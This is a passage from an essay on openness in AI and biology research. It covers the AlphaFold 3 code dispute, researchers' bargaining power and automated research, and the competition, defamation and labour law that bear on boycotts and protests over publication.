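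Within a week, ten scientists had written an open letter to *Nature*. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues), accepts that companies have a right to profit from their inventions, but objects to a company getting the prestige of a scientific paper for material suited to an announcement on its own website. The paper included pseudocode, an outline of the program in a mixture of words and code, but the letter estimated that turning this into a working system would take months.

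*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said that the journal's policy of making code available allowed exceptions. In Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), she mentioned biosecurity among the factors the journal considers. Biosecurity was a weak defence in this case. John Jumper, one of the AlphaFold 3 paper's senior authors, reportedly said that DeepMind had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the added risk. ASBMB Today's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* notes that DeepMind never explicitly gave biosecurity as its reason. The company had an obvious commercial reason, since its sister company Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to design drugs.

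After more than 500 people had signed the letter, DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs said on X that they would release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. The letter had more than 1,000 signatures by the end of May, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*. DeepMind raised the website's daily limit to 20 and released the code and weights on 11 November, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). A post on X is unlikely to be an enforceable contract, but breaking the promise would have been embarrassing with so many scientists watching.

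Google DeepMind's request form for the AlphaFold 3 weights limits them to non-commercial organisations and leaves each decision to Google's "sole discretion". Users may not share the weights outside their organisation or use the model's output to train a similar system. Every copy contains an identifier that links it to the person who requested it. The code's Creative Commons licence bans commercial use and requires adaptations to be shared under the same terms. DeepMind released the code for running the trained model, but described the training method only in the paper.

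By early 2026, independent models based on the AlphaFold 3 paper had come close to matching AlphaFold 3, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’*. One of them, OpenFold3, comes from a group that includes Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University. Five companies are training it further on private data that they don't reveal to each other, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. The pseudocode was therefore valuable, even though it took time to use. In the long run, a paper that describes a method properly can matter more than restricted access to the weights.

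On 10 February 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a more powerful system, IsoDDE, with a 27-page report that gives little detail about how it works. The company has no plans to reveal the "secret sauce" behind it, according to a *Nature* news article that Scientific American republished. AlQuraishi called IsoDDE an advance on the scale of an AlphaFold 4, but complained that "we know nothing of the details". This time there was no journal paper that researchers could refuse to review or challenge under a journal's policy.

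*Nature* had defended its decision in an editorial, arguing that most of the world's research is privately funded and never reaches a journal, so journals should work with companies to publish more of it. IsoDDE makes that argument look stronger than it did in 2024. But nothing indicates that the protest caused Isomorphic's secrecy, and the company's drug-development deals, potentially worth billions of pounds, would be enough to explain it. DeepMind also still shares some biological models. In 2026 it published a *Nature* paper on AlphaGenome, which analyses DNA, and Google DeepMind's *Access AlphaGenome on Hugging Face* offers the model and code for download.

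### Why some of these efforts worked

The table compares the four cases.

| Case | What researchers could withhold | What they got | What stayed closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Machine Learning Journal*, 2001 | Their work as editors | A free journal that replaced it for many authors | The old journal |
| Apple, 2016 | Their labour | Permission for AI staff to publish | Whatever Apple chose not to publish |
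| *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2018 | Papers, reviews and editing | Little, since the journal launched as planned | Subscription articles |
| AlphaFold 3, 2024 | Scientific approval | Code and weights for non-commercial use | Commercial use and the training code |

Where researchers succeeded, they controlled something hard to replace. Apple needed to hire AI researchers, and the old journal depended on its editors. DeepMind wanted scientists to treat AlphaFold 3 as a scientific achievement, but a thousand of them said they couldn't check it.

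It also helped that any reader of the AlphaFold 3 paper could see that the code was missing, and that DeepMind could satisfy much of the complaint by posting it. A general demand for more openness would have been easier to answer with a friendly statement.

Finally, neither company had to give up much revenue. Apple kept its product secrets, and DeepMind kept drug companies from using AlphaFold 3 without a deal. Even so, the free release of AlphaFold reportedly caused friction inside Google because it brought prestige but little direct revenue, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team by August 2026.

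The silent rival meets none of these conditions. It has submitted no paper, so critics can't point to missing code, and its improvement is worth money because competitors lack it. It is vulnerable only in recruitment, because candidates could ask at interview what its researchers have published lately, and some might go elsewhere if the answer is nothing. The same applies to the papers that DeepMind reportedly delays. Outsiders can't protest about a paper they have never heard of, but job applicants can ask about the policy.

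### High pay and automated research

Leading AI researchers seem to have more bargaining power than ever. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (July 2026) describes a small group who can get enormous pay and keep moving between companies. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, had just left Google for OpenAI, and Jumper had gone to Anthropic.

They don't appear to be using much of this power to keep research open. Axios lists their demands as money, computing power, influence over what the company builds and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. Publishing isn't among them, though one news article isn't enough evidence that nobody asks for it. Apple's experience suggests that permission to publish is also not enough to keep people, since more than 400 of its former employees now work at OpenAI.

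Very high pay could weaken the norm of open publication, because a company can outbid a more open employer and people who hold shares in their company gain from its secrets. But a researcher who is already rich can afford to turn down a job on principle. Dario Amodei has reportedly worried about people joining Anthropic for the money and not the mission, so at least one employer still thinks other motives matter. Such a company has some reason to care what its researchers think of its publication policy.

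AI that does research is probably the bigger threat to this kind of leverage. A company doesn't have to offer an AI system credit for its discoveries or risk losing it to a more open employer. The fewer human researchers a company needs, the less it loses when some refuse to join. Axios reports that some researchers already fear losing bargaining power as AI takes over more of their work. If they want a lasting right to publish, it would make sense to ask for it now, in a contract that an outsider can enforce.

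Automation may also make secrecy less valuable. If AI systems can turn pseudocode into a working program in days, leaving out the code protects a company for much less time than it did in 2024. Outsiders might also rediscover an unpublished method sooner. Both effects would lower *T* in the repeated game and make openness easier to sustain, but only if outsiders' models and computing power were not too far behind those of the leading companies, which is far from certain.

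### Boycotts and competition law

Individual researchers are free to decide where to work and what to review. American competition law may apply when they agree with each other to refuse, because it bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a boycott very differently depending on who takes part and what they want.

In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the constitutional right to free speech protected a peaceful boycott of white-owned shops in Mississippi, whose organisers demanded racial equality. Eight years later, in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association*, it ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. Higher fees might well have improved the defence of the poor, but the lawyers also stood to gain financially, and the Court treated their boycott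 as illegal price-fixing.

The pledge against *Nature Machine Intelligence* looks much closer to the first case, because the signatories wanted free access for everyone and asked for no payment. A group of scientists who refuse to review papers without code should be fairly safe for the same reason, but a group that refused to review until journals paid them would be taking a greater risk.

Companies have to be much more careful. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to sell to shops that also stocked cheap copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held the boycott unlawful, even though the designers argued that they were only protecting themselves from copying. AI companies that agreed to deny computing power or business to a rival until it published its methods would be acting quite similarly. An agreement not to hire the rival's staff would raise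 the same problem as the no-recruitment agreements that led to lawsuits which Apple, Google and others paid to settle.

A company can still decide on its own to publish, and say publicly that it hopes others will follow. Several companies could probably agree on a common format for publishing research they have already decided to release. The legal risk increases when they agree to punish anyone who doesn't join.

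### Accusing a company in public

Before the lab accuses the rival of secretly using its method, it should consider that the rival could sue for defamation if the accusation is false and damages its reputation. The lab can't see inside the rival's data centre, so it may be wrong. The AlphaFold 3 letter carried little risk because everyone could see that the code was missing.

American defamation law protects critics more than English law does. In the United States, a company that counts as a public figure has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A leading AI company would probably count as a public figure in a debate about its research. In England, critics generally have to prove that a factual claim is true or rely on another defence, such as honest opinion. Since January 2014, however, a company suing there has had to show that the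 statement caused it serious financial loss, or was likely to.

Defending a libel suit can be expensive. In 2008 the science writer Simon Singh wrote that the British Chiropractic Association promoted "bogus" treatments, and the association sued him. In 2010 the Court of Appeal held that the remark was opinion and not a claim of deliberate dishonesty. The association then dropped the case, after Singh had spent two years fighting it.

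The lab would be safer saying only what it can document, such as that the rival has published nothing on training for two years and hasn't answered a letter asking whether it uses the method. Readers can draw their own conclusions, but even a careful insinuation can lead to a lawsuit if it turns out to be false.

### Protesting against one's own employer

The rival's own engineers have the most influence over it, and they also take the greatest risk. Staff who speak out may be dismissed or fear a lawsuit, as the disputes at OpenAI and DeepMind in 2026 showed.

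American labour law gives employees who protest together some protection, even if they have no union. The National Labor Relations Act forbids most private employers from punishing staff for acting together to improve their working conditions. Engineers who jointly ask for the right to publish could argue that this right is a working condition, because their future jobs depend on their published work. The argument is weaker if they say only that the company owes more to science. The law also doesn't protect supervisors, who may include many of the senior researchers the company would most fear losing.

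The wording of a protest can also matter. In *NLRB v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953), a television station fired technicians who had handed out leaflets during a contract dispute calling its programmes second-rate. The Supreme Court upheld the firings because the leaflets attacked the company's product without mentioning the dispute or working conditions. Engineers who want to publish would therefore do better to ask openly for a change in their own employment terms than to tell customers that the company's models are built on other people's research.
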